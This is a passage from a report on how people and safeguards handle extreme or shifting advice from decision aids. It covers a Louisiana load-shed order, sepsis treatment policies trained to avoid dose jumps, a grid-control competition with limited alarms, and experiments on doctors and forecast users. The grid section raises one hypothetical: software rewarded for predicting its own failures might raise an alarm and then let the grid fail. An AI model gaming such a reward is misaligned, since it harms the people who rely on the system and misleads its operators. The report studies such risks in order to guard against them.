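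Entergy's staff phoned back at 4:25 to ask about the plan, and only then learned that MISO no longer expected it to work. They began disconnecting customers at 4:33. By 4:53 the danger had fallen below MISO's emergency threshold, and all of Entergy's customers had power again by 10:41 pm. Entergy cut 458 MW in total, and another utility, Cleco, also disconnected some customers. The Louisiana House of Representatives' *HR No. 257* puts the number of customers affected by 5 pm at about 102,771, citing Entergy's outage map.

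The resolution also refers to a "three-minute warning" from MISO to Entergy. According to Entergy's timeline, the first disconnection came 13 minutes after the order and 34 minutes after the emergency was declared. Entergy's customers had no warning, because the company had expected the plan to work and did not use its communication procedures beforehand.

#### The basis for the order

MISO's study found that if the 500-kilovolt line from Franklin to McKnight failed, a smaller line would overload so badly that failures could spread. Under the procedure behind such orders, as Entergy describes it, MISO has 15 minutes to study whether a failure would spread if analysis shows that it would push a line above 125% of its emergency rating. If the study predicts a spreading failure that would cut off more than 1,000 MW, MISO declares a temporary limit and aims to bring the grid back within it in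 30 minutes. MISO also treats the case as an emergency if the study does not finish in time, whereas in 2003 operators carried on as normal when an analysis was missing.

Entergy's software still showed that no cut was necessary if operators carried out the plan. In June, Entergy Louisiana's *May 25 Load Shed Event* (2025) reported to the regulator that Entergy and MISO were working to understand why their models disagreed. By August, Entergy attributed the difference to the narrower scope of its models and understood that MISO's had shown a voltage problem. That makes MISO's answer more credible, particularly since Entergy had good reason to defend its own.

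The order to cut power may well have been right, but what happened afterwards cannot prove it, because the Franklin-McKnight line did not fail. MISO says only that spreading outages "may have resulted" without the cut. Starting at 6:18 pm, operators used Entergy's plan to help restore power, and it helped avoid another cut the next day. But this is weak evidence that the plan would have worked at 4:20, when demand and flows were different.

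#### What waiting would have risked

Under the earlier rule, a hold is justified when the chance of a fault exceeds *C* / (*L* + *C*). Delaying a precautionary cut does harm only if the feared failure happens during the delay. Suppose a needless cut causes a loss (*L*) of 1 and a spreading blackout causes a loss of 100.

| Chance that the line fails during the check | Cost of delay (*C*) | Hold if the chance of a fault exceeds |
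|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 in 50 | 2 | 67% |

When two models disagree, waiting to resolve the disagreement might be justified if the line is very unlikely to fail in the next ten minutes, but probably not if a storm is approaching it. Grid rules require operators to prepare for any credible single failure within a fixed time. This may sometimes cause a needless cut, but operators don't have to estimate a small probability under pressure while the grid is at risk.

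Delay also made the cut less selective. Entergy normally disconnects local circuits in a sequence that leaves customers critical to public safety until last. That method had removed only 75 MW by 4:39, so staff switched to opening breakers on the transmission system, which was faster but did not follow that sequence. Entergy Louisiana says there was also too little time to call on customers who had agreed in advance to reduce their use. The vague order also caused delay. Slidell belonged to Cleco, so Entergy's distribution staff could not cut power there, and Entergy understood the rules to require it to pass on MISO's wording verbatim.

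#### What a flag could have changed

The order was an extreme departure from the advice at 12:56, and Entergy's staff reasonably asked what had happened to the plan. They had to make a phone call to find out, five minutes into the time available. MISO could have included the answer in the order: "This replaces our 12:56 advice. The switching plan no longer works because voltage would fall too low." Reading that aloud takes about ten seconds. Including the explanation would probably have saved time, although critics of flags usually worry that they cause delay.

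An earlier flag would have been even more useful. At 4:04, when MISO asked for the plan to be studied again, it could have added that a cut was possible if the plan failed. Entergy might then have used those 16 minutes to choose circuits and warn its largest customers. RTO Insider's *MISO Says Public Communication Needs Work After NOLA Load Shed* (2025) reports that MISO admitted to its board that it should have done more to communicate the danger beforehand. Entergy's *A message to customers in South Louisiana* asks for as much warning as possible of any future cut, and for the need for it to be "clear to the utility".

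The emergency stemmed from a shortage of power plants and lines, which better communication would not have removed. A consumer group's summary of the reviews by Entergy, MISO and the regulator's staff, *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025), lists better modelling, clearer emergency procedures and more transmission capacity among the recommendations.

### Learned models and the control room

Utilities use AI for a growing range of work. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the state's regulators have audited how utilities there use AI and warned that a "growing dependency" on it creates new risks to critical infrastructure. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* covers uses such as forecasting and the connection of data centres. Learned agents also run simulated grids in research competitions. None of these uses involves a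 learned model telling a control room to disconnect a district, but a forecast can still influence that decision. If a learned model suddenly predicted 500 MW more demand for the evening, operators could start preparing a cut even though the model hadn't recommended one.

A learned adviser would also be harder to check than the tools in Ohio and Louisiana. Engineers could explain a power-flow result by naming the line that might fail and the one that would then overload. They could also rerun the calculation months later, as investigators did for the 2003 blackout. A learned model may give the same recommendation without any such explanation, and nobody can examine that recommendation afterwards unless the utility has logged the model's inputs and version.

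Operators could check the advice with older tools. If a learned adviser recommended cutting 500 MW, contingency analysis could show whether any single failure would now cause an overload, and whether the cut would prevent it. If no failure would cause an overload, operators would need another explanation for the advice before acting on it. But the adviser and the contingency analysis might both depend on the same state estimate. If that estimate includes a transmission line that is out of service, both could wrongly show that no cut is needed. In 2003, the quickest way to catch that error was to call the company at the other end of the transmission line.

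## Simulations of treatment and grid advisers that avoid or announce extreme moves

Researchers have tested learned advisers on simulated power grids and on the records of past hospital patients, where an extreme recommendation can't hurt anyone. Most of these advisers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties which action to choose in each situation. Researchers call the resulting rule a policy. The software can learn it by trial and error in a simulator or from records of what people did and what happened.

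Some studies train a treatment adviser to avoid sudden dose changes. Others leave a grid adviser free to act but give it a small number of alarms to warn the operator.

### A sepsis adviser that jumped between doses

Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors treat this with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They have to change the vasopressor dose gradually. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

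In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) tested whether a learned policy avoids abrupt dose changes. They retrained an earlier adviser on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and compared its advice with what doctors had given 2,160 patients whose records were not used in training. The software chose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). The largest possible change in one step was therefore 0.786 mcg/kg/min, from nothing to the top level or back. Doctors usually regard any dose above 0.5 mcg/kg/min as high.

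The doctors made a jump that large at some point in the treatment of 57 patients (2.6%), while the learned policy would have done so for 756 (35%). The policy chose each dose to suit the patient's current condition, and its training did not discourage large changes from the previous dose.

Jia and colleagues made two modifications. They added the change from the previous dose to the facts that the policy receives about each patient. They also added a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

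λ × max(|change| − 0.75, 0)

Here the change is the recommended dose minus the dose in the previous step, and λ sets the weight of the term. A change of up to 0.75 adds nothing to the loss, and a full jump adds 0.036λ. After retraining, 170 patients (7.87%) still had a full jump, 77.5% fewer than before but three times as many as under the doctors. The paper reports only the combined effect of the two modifications, so either could account for most of the reduction.

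| | Doctors | Learned policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a full jump | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

A move from 0.04 to 0.786 changes the dose by 0.746, which is below the threshold, so it is neither penalized nor counted. It would be nearly as abrupt for the patient as a move above the threshold. The paper's graph of each patient's largest change does suggest that the modified advice is generally smoother.

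### What the estimated values are worth

The policy with the most jumps also had the highest estimated value. This value is the sum of rewards: 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days, minus 15 if not, and smaller amounts for changes in organ failure and in lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs are under stress. By these estimates, smoothing the doses removed 2.83 of the 3.74 points that the learned policy had gained over the doctors, or about three-quarters.

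The estimated disadvantage of avoiding full jumps may not be real. Jia and colleagues fitted a model of how patients' conditions change and used it to calculate how each policy would perform, but no patient was treated under either policy. Doctors rarely made full jumps, so the records contain little about what happens after one, and the calculation may have missed the harm.

*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) points out that doctors' treatment decisions in the same database probably also drew on unrecorded information. If doctors gave high doses mainly to patients who looked sicker than their charts indicated, a model trained only on the charts will wrongly attribute some of the deaths to the drug.

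A further problem is that sepsis researchers usually average the records into four-hour blocks. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined how such blocks affect insulin dosing. In real intensive-care records, the blocks made more than 70% of the insulin changes prompted by an abnormal glucose reading appear to come before that reading. Frost and colleagues then trained policies on data from 30 simulated diabetic patients and ran them in the same simulator, where they could check the true result. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated doctor it had learned from. The standard method of estimating value from the records had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than these policies achieved.

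Four-hour blocks also make the record of jumps less accurate. If a nurse raises a dose from zero to 0.8 in small steps over half an hour, the blocks can show a single jump from zero to the top level. A brief interruption of the drug may not show up. Some of the doctors' 57 jumps may therefore have been gradual changes, and some real jumps may be missing.

As further evidence, Jia and colleagues report that patients died least often when their doctors had given about the dose the policy would have recommended. But this held for both the original and the modified policy, even though one recommended vasopressors 38% of the time and the other 24%, so it can't show which policy is better. The pattern may only reflect that patients who need unusual doses are sicker.

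### Penalising dangerous doses

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) made the modified policy part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A team of safety engineers, machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change in the dose a patient receives. Only five concerned the design and training of the policy. The others included a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's miscalculation, test results from the wrong patient, and a doctor who accepts a sharp change because they trust the software too much. A penalty during training does not address these causes, so the safety case also relies on pump alarms and on nurses who question odd orders.

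In the proposed workflow, the doctor chooses a dose, sees the software's dose, and then makes the final decision. This gives the hospital a record of how far the advice moved the doctor. The main safety requirement was that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". The team judged that the software met it, with sudden changes in 8% of patients compared with 3% under the doctors. They had not set a limit in advance, so another hospital could reasonably disagree. They had not run a randomised trial.

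Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, penalised dangerous doses instead of dangerous changes. They worked with the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis adviser that also learned from MIMIC-III, and defined four situations that it should avoid:

- leaving low blood pressure almost untreated
- giving the top vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
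- giving no fluids to a patient who probably lacks them
- giving the maximum fluids to a patient who already has too much

Any such decision in the training data now incurred a penalty of 30 points. Doctors had made these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or about 2.2%. The original AI Clinician chose them 20,079 times and the retrained version 18,929 times, which is 12% fewer than the doctors but only 6% fewer than the original. The estimated value of the AI's policy fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, while the value of the doctors' decisions was about 0. Festor and colleagues caution that some fall was inevitable because the new scoring includes the penalties, and that such estimates depend heavily on how researchers define the reward.

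Some of the decisions counted as unsafe were probably deliberate. For example, patients with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. The database did not contain the doctor's reason, as was also true when the monitor flagged a missing heparin order.

A penalty on dangerous doses and a penalty on jumps discourage different mistakes, and they can conflict. Suppose a patient on the top vasopressor dose, 0.786, now has high blood pressure. Festor's penalty discourages staying at that dose, and Jia's discourages dropping straight to zero. A step down to 0.27 avoids both penalties. An adviser trained only to avoid jumps could leave the patient on the top dose indefinitely, because a constant dose involves no jumps.

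### Treatment policies in 2025 and 2026

Newer work tries to prevent unsafe advice more generally. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) train a "guardian" to recognise combinations of condition and treatment that occur in past records. Training then excludes policies that would often lead patients outside those combinations, and separate limits apply to measurements that doctors want to keep within a safe range. Estimated mortality under the resulting policy was 78% lower than under the doctors' decisions. A reduction that large would be extraordinary for any sepsis treatment, and the estimate comes from past records, not a trial. The guardian could also exclude the right response to a rare emergency because few doctors in the records had faced one.

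Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, cap the number of times anyone reassesses the patient and changes the treatment plan. The software chooses both the plan and the time of the next reassessment. At each reassessment, it must leave enough margin to cover whatever might go wrong before the next one. For instance, if the limit for lactate is 8.5 and lactate could rise by 0.5 an hour, a two-hour gap is acceptable only if the level is now 7.5 or lower. The same reasoning could be used to set when a hold expires.

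With eight reassessments, one version of this method stayed within the safety limit in 100% of simulated runs. The same training method with evenly spaced reassessments did so in 0.6%. Another version was safe in 99.6% of runs, but its rate of appropriate treatment increases was only 16%, against 88% for the best. A high safety score therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy treats patients more intensively when they need it. However, the simulator represented a single patient and was itself learned from records, and the experiments used a fixed margin instead of the adjustable one in the theory.

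Avoiding jumps can't guarantee good treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) describes a policy that reduced treatment as patients got sicker. Doctors may withdraw vasopressors and provide comfort care when patients are dying, but the database doesn't label these cases. A model that copies the records can therefore learn to give very sick patients less of these drugs.

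Ren and Liao exposed the problem by varying each patient's lactate across 15 levels, from low to extremely high, while keeping everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. One model's combined dose of fluids and vasopressors fell to about 15% below its starting level before partly recovering, while another model's rose by about 10%. The faulty model had looked better on the usual measures, with a prediction error of 0.0098 against 0.0742, because it imitated the doctors more closely. A limit on abrupt dose changes would have missed the fault, since a policy can withdraw a drug from a deteriorating patient in small, smooth steps.

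They attribute the fault partly to the model's access to previous doses, which lets it continue a trend without accounting for why the trend began. This complicates Jia's remedy, which also gives the policy information about the previous dose. The two models differed in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, anyone who adds past advice to an adviser's inputs should repeat a test like this one afterwards.

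The reward can create a similar bias. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides simulated sepsis patients and penalizes aggressive vasopressor use. Its measure of organ failure also rises with the vasopressor dose, as the standard clinical score does. Raising the dose therefore lowers the reward immediately, even when the patient needs the drug, and the benefit must appear elsewhere in the score to offset the loss.

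### A grid adviser with three alarms to spend

In 2021, researchers from the French grid operator RTE and other institutions ran a competition to test alarms instead of limits. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Entrants submitted software that ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps. The software could switch lines, reconfigure substations and change the output of power plants. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. If any customers lost power, the run ended in failure.

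The software could also raise an alarm to warn that it might be about to fail, and specify which of three areas was at risk. Each alarm used up 1 unit of the operator's attention. Attention recovered at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3, and the software couldn't raise an alarm when less than 1 unit was left. Starting from the maximum, it could raise three alarms in quick succession, but would then have to wait 16 hours for a fourth.

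The organisers wanted the alarm to come 35 minutes before a failure, to give an operator time to study the problem. They ignored alarms in the last 10 minutes as too late, and alarms more than an hour ahead as too vague. For an alarm *m* minutes before the failure, the paper gives the score as

100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *F*,

where *F* is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. An alarm 25 minutes ahead is 10 minutes from the ideal, so it earns 100 × (1 − 10/25) = 60 in the right area and about 40 in the wrong one.

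| What happened | Right area | Wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, alarm 35 minutes before | 100 | 67 |
| Failure, alarm 25 minutes before | 60 | 40 |
| Failure, alarm 15 minutes before | 20 | 13 |
| Failure, no valid alarm | −200 | −200 |
| No failure | 100 | 100 |

Even a badly timed alarm in the wrong area scores over 200 points more than silence. False alarms lose no points directly, but they use up attention. An adviser with one unit of attention left should therefore compare the chance of a failure now with the chance at each later moment in the 16 hours when it would have to stay silent.

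These alarms concern the chance that the adviser's plan will fail. That chance can be high even when the advice is the same as yesterday's, so the alarms differ from a flag that marks a departure from past advice.

#### How the entrants used their alarms

About 100 people took part. The two best entries each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Without any alarms, each would have averaged zero on the alarm score, with 100 points for each of its 16 successes and −200 for each of its eight failures. The winner's official alarm score was 51.94, the runner-up's was 31.17, and the fifth-placed entry's was −5.50.

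The alarms predicted when failures would happen much better than where. The published scores for individual failures fit a more lenient formula than the printed one. It squares the timing term, so an alarm 45 minutes ahead in the wrong area earned 56 points instead of 40. Under that formula, the scores imply that eight of the nine valid alarms from the top two entries were for the wrong area.

Most alarms did not precede a failure. The winner raised an average of 0.63 alarms a day over runs totaling about 132 simulated days, which implies roughly 83 alarms, and five failures had a valid warning. Many of the other alarms may have marked real danger that the software then resolved by itself, but they would still have interrupted an operator who ended up having nothing to do.

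The difference between the entries came partly from how they planned. The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted more quickly to any overload, and its attention budget was below 1 unit 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one simulated January week, the runner-up used its last unit on an alarm 75 minutes before a failure, which was too early for the alarm to count. It then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout, and failed without a valid warning. The winner got through the same moment with four actions. A monitor that measured the distance from the normal layout might have detected the runner-up's trouble after it had run out of alarms.

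Some failures came minutes after the opponent disconnected a major line, too fast for anyone to predict. Software needs a form of contingency analysis to warn of such failures while everything still works.

Marot and colleagues tested this by attaching separate alarm rules to two simple advisers. They used 24 month-long runs, all of which ended in failure. The basic rule raised an alarm if a line was out and another was overloaded. The extended rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack.

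| Adviser | Valid alarms, basic rule | Valid alarms, extended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Takes expert corrective action | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

An overload nearly always leads to failure when the adviser does nothing, so a simple rule that flags overloads predicts failure well. The expert adviser fixes many overloads, so the same rule raises many false alarms. An external monitor therefore has to account for what the adviser can handle, and predicting failure gets harder as the adviser improves.

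Rewarding software for predicting its own failures also gives it an incentive to raise an alarm and then let the grid fail as predicted. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior in the failed runs of the top entries and found no sign of it.

### Grid assistants since the competition

The most recent work on these simulated grids, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), uses a successor to the competition's benchmark. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the methods, including a competition entry with a separate module that raised an alarm when the software couldn't clear an overload.

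Some newer designs limit when the software may act. In *RL2Grid* (2025), the learned policy acts only when a line passes a safety threshold. Otherwise, a fixed rule either does nothing or moves the grid back towards its original layout. This would have stopped the runner-up's software from drifting away from that layout when lines were safe, but it would not have prevented the software's worst moves, which came during an emergency.

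Other designs give operators a choice. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests several plans within three seconds and carries out only the one the operator confirms. GridOptions, a case study in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), also offers a set of plans for relieving overloaded lines. An extreme plan is easier to recognise beside milder ones. However, according to the same paper, GridOptions still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability, so operators would see the options without knowing how far to trust each one.

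Grid advisers now include language models as well as learned policies. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents GridDebugAgent, which uses GPT-4o to diagnose faults in a simulated network. Its tools can disconnect lines and cut customers' load, among other actions. After each action, it runs a power-flow calculation and checks for violations. In one example, it disconnected a line, found that the voltage was too high at two points, turned down some generators and confirmed that the problem was gone. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes Grid-Agent, which tries repairs in an isolated copy of the network and can undo them before accepting them.

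These checks use physics instead of the model's own confidence, an advance on the 2021 alarms. They can stop a language model from recommending a cut that wouldn't work. But unless the software also looks for milder alternatives, a plan to disconnect 50,000 homes could pass every check even if a smaller cut would have been enough. Bad data can mislead these checks, as it can contingency analysis. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) warns that missing and wrong readings can be common in real grids, and that learned models may react badly even to tiny errors.

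### Limiting change or raising an alarm

Suppose a hospital caps changes in the vasopressor dose at 0.2 mcg/kg/min in each four-hour step. A patient is on 0.786 when a faulty blood-pressure reading leads the adviser to recommend stopping the drug. The cap limits the change to a cut to 0.586, which protects the patient from a sudden collapse. But the cut looks like ordinary weaning, so a doctor has little reason to check the reading. If the fault persists, the dose reaches zero at the fourth step, 12 hours after the first cut. An alarm would have shown the doctor the recommendation to stop, along with a warning, before the dose changed.

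In an emergency, the same cap could be the greater danger. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and the adviser correctly recommends going from zero to 0.786, the cap limits the first dose to 0.2 and delays the full dose by 12 hours. An alarm leaves the full recommendation in place, but it works only if a doctor is free to respond and hasn't learned to ignore alarms.

Hospitals can combine a cap with a warning by showing the original figure beside the capped one and letting a doctor override the cap. A penalty in training doesn't allow this, because a policy that has learned to avoid jumps may never produce the extreme recommendation, leaving nothing to show or log. Jia's penalty also doesn't rule out jumps, since 170 patients would still have had a full one. A hospital that wants both safety and a warning should put the limit in separate software and keep the adviser's unaltered output.

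The choice between limiting a change and raising an alarm also depends on whether making part of the change brings part of the benefit. Vasopressor doses should usually change gradually even when the advice is right, so a limit does little harm outside emergencies. A grid operator who disconnects only a third of the load that must be shed may leave people without power and still lose the network. An alarm makes more sense than a limit for decisions like that, as long as someone has time to act on it.

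### What past records leave out

Records show what happened to patients under the treatment they received. If the policy recommends the top dose at noon and the doctor gives none, the policy's next recommendation is based on the four o'clock record of an untreated patient. That recommendation might have been quite different if the doctor had followed the advice. The 35% figure therefore describes the policy's recommendations for patients whose treatment was chosen by other people. In real use, the share of patients with a jump could be higher or lower.

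The studies also provide little evidence about faults. The learned policy's jumps came from the way it was trained, on data the researchers had cleaned. Ren and Liao came closest to simulating a fault when they added random errors to one blood test and found that the model with access to past doses reacted more. None of the treatment studies simulated a mix-up of two patients' files or a software change partway through a stay. They don't show what share of extreme departures comes from faults, which a hospital needs to know to decide when to hold such a recommendation.

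In the grid competition, no operator received the alarms, and they had no effect on what happened next. The attention budget is a sensible guess at how people tire of interruptions, but the organisers chose its numbers. Experiments with people are needed to show whether operators or doctors would respond well to a warning, or notice an unsafe dose without one.

Such experiments are rare for treatment policies. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 in which software learned a policy from past records. Three had tested the policy prospectively in people, two had tested it in a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on records. Jia and colleagues discuss a cheaper intermediate step in their safety case: running the adviser on live patients without showing anyone its advice. A few months of this would show how often the advice jumps when the data contain blanks,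 delays and mislabelled samples, and staff could trace each jump to its cause while the evidence was fresh.

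## Experiments on how people respond to extreme, changing or flagged advice

A flag is worth the interruption only if people would otherwise miss some bad advice. Researchers at Imperial College London tested how much doctors catch without a flag by showing them dangerous dose recommendations in a simulated intensive-care unit. Other experiments have examined how people react to changing forecasts, software updates and false warnings. No published experiment appears to have tested a notice telling users that a recommendation differs from earlier advice in the same case.

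### Doctors facing extreme doses

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors did a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis. The doctors examined a mannequin, read the chart and monitor, and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. A screen then showed them an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. They could revise their doses or ask for a senior or second opinion, and they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

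Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe, with far too much or far too little of a drug. One called for a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| Doctor's response | Unsafe advice (76) | Safe advice (152) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for another opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Did at least one of these | 92% | Between 36% and 65% |

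These percentages imply that doctors would have stopped 63 of the unsafe recommendations, asked for help with seven and missed six. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because doctors had wanted another opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice. The paper gives no matching figure for safe advice, so the range in the table is derived from the two rows above it. It implies that doctors also stopped or escalated at least a third of the safe recommendations.

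The doctors' rejections of safe advice matter when unsafe advice is rare. Unsafe advice made up a third of the recommendations in the simulation, but suppose it is 1 in 1,000 on a real ward. If doctors behaved the same way there, then out of 100,000 recommendations they would stop 83 unsafe ones and about 29,000 safe ones. A hospital therefore could not treat every rejection as a sign of a fault. Many of the 29,000 would be reasonable disagreements, since nobody knows the ideal doses for sepsis and the doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely.

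Doctors noticed the unsafe advice but did little to investigate it. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors, who looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe but did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more often. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found no clear increase in attention to the explanations either, although the sample was too small to rule one out. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. A hospital that tests a flag should therefore measure what doctors do after seeing it, because their opinion of the flag may not predict their behaviour.

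A researcher playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind in one unsafe case. Two of the 38 doctors gave in, both juniors who had been about to stop the advice. Junior doctors also asked for another opinion more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), so their safety record may depend on a senior colleague being available.

Extreme advice may also influence doctors who reject it. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. An extreme recommended dose is further from the doctor's own, so even a slight pull towards it produces a larger shift.

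The simulation was probably easier than a real ward in some ways. The doctors had no time pressure, and they knew nobody had yet tested the tool on live patients. The researchers invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, which they acknowledge could inflate the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped.

The experiment's main limit here is that each doctor made one decision per patient, so there was no earlier advice to depart from and no flag. It measures how well experts spot a dose that is wrong for the patient in front of them. Ruth's case manager has a harder task because 10 hours looks ordinary on its own, so people in that position would probably catch fewer than 83% of the errors.

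Other researchers caution against assuming that people will catch bad advice. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes research by Morey, Rayo and Woods, who argue that hospitals must test staff and software together, including when the software performs badly. Their own article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, reports that even carefully designed collaborations between people and AI can have unpredictable blind spots. There is hardly any evidence for power grids. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) built a thorough test of an adviser for control rooms, with measures of trust, speed and heart rate, but reported results from only one pilot participant.

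### Forecasts that change

Weather forecasters have long worried that people stop trusting a forecast that changes, which is one reason the National Hurricane Center moves its official track in small steps. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested this in three experiments with psychology students. Participants saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, then advised a school whether to close. The penalty was 2 points for closing and 6 points for staying open in six or more inches of snow. The two forecasts differed in half of the pairs, usually by two inches. The Tuesday forecast was exactly right half the time and off by two inches otherwise. After learning the outcome, participants rated their trust from 1 to 6.

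The table gives the loss of trust as Cohen's *d*, a standardised measure on which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 363 | 162 | 158 |
| Loss of trust when the forecast changed | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Loss of trust when the forecast was wrong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

In all three experiments, being wrong reduced trust more than changing the forecast did. In the first two, participants also trusted a forecast that changed and proved right more than one that held steady and proved wrong. In the third, every change crossed the six-inch line and so reversed the advice on closing. The difference there shrank to 3.21 against 3.11 and was no longer statistically significant. This experiment is the closest to an aid that recommends "continue" for months and then "stop", and it suggests that reversals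 reduce trust more than adjustments do.

*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), a follow-up with more realistic forecasts, found no loss of trust when forecasts changed. In the study, 398 students saw 130 pairs of forecasts based on records of a real snowstorm, with changes of up to eight inches. Each extra inch of change slightly raised trust, cutting the odds of a lower rating by 7–8%, while each inch of error raised those odds by 15%. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a change alerts people to uncertainty and leads them to decide more cautiously. The two sets of results differ on whether change does harm, but neither supports hiding an accurate revision to protect trust.

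The experiments also suggest that showing people old advice does not make them cling to it. In the first 2020 experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised participants' own estimates by 0.83 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by only 0.11. Participants largely treated the new forecast as a replacement, which is sensible for weather because forecasts usually improve as the day approaches. But Ruth's March assessment is no more likely to be correct than December's just because it is newer. If case managers have the same habit, they may give a faulty new figure too much weight even with the old one beside it.

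Participants became more careful after the forecast changed. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same. Closing was a precaution with little downside in that game, as briefly delaying a cut in home care usually is.

Showing two figures can also mislead people about the future. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, describe a "trend effect": people who see that a forecast has risen expect it to rise again. Under the martingale principle, a rational forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable. A case manager who sees 40 become 10 might conclude that Ruth is improving quickly and will soon need no help. A longer record (40, 40, 40, 40, 10) would show that there was a single jump.

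### Updates that break users' expectations

People who use an aid for long enough learn when to rely on it. An update can make that knowledge wrong, even if it makes the aid more accurate. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They found that ordinary retraining often produced incompatible updates, and that such updates could make people and the aid perform worse together.

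In an invented example, an old model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Its user has learned to recognise the other 20, decides those by hand and gets 18 right, for a total of 98. A new model is right in 90 cases: 72 of the original 80 and 18 of the other 20. Its compatibility with the old model is 72/80, or 90%. If the user keeps deciding the same 20 cases by hand and again gets 18 right, the total falls to 72 + 18 = 90, although the model's accuracy has risen by 10 points.

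Flagging every changed answer would mark 26 cases, of which 18 are corrections and 8 are new errors. The user already decides the corrected cases by hand. If the user also decides the 8 cases with new errors and is right 90% of the time, the total recovers to about 97. The flags help a great deal in this example, even though most of them are false alarms.

Without such help, users have to learn the new model's weaknesses from its mistakes. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes substantial drops in performance after updates and a gradual recovery as users adjust, and argues that the recovery takes longer when users cannot see how the model's reasoning has changed. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) offers a way to study this adjustment. It analyses 7,200 decisions by 240 people who worked with AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and separates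 how often people change their expectations of the AI from how large the changes are. An average shift of 2 points could mean that everyone moved by 2, or that one person in ten moved by 20 and the rest ignored the evidence. A notice that catches people's attention would help if most were ignoring the evidence, but would do little if everyone was already responding to it.

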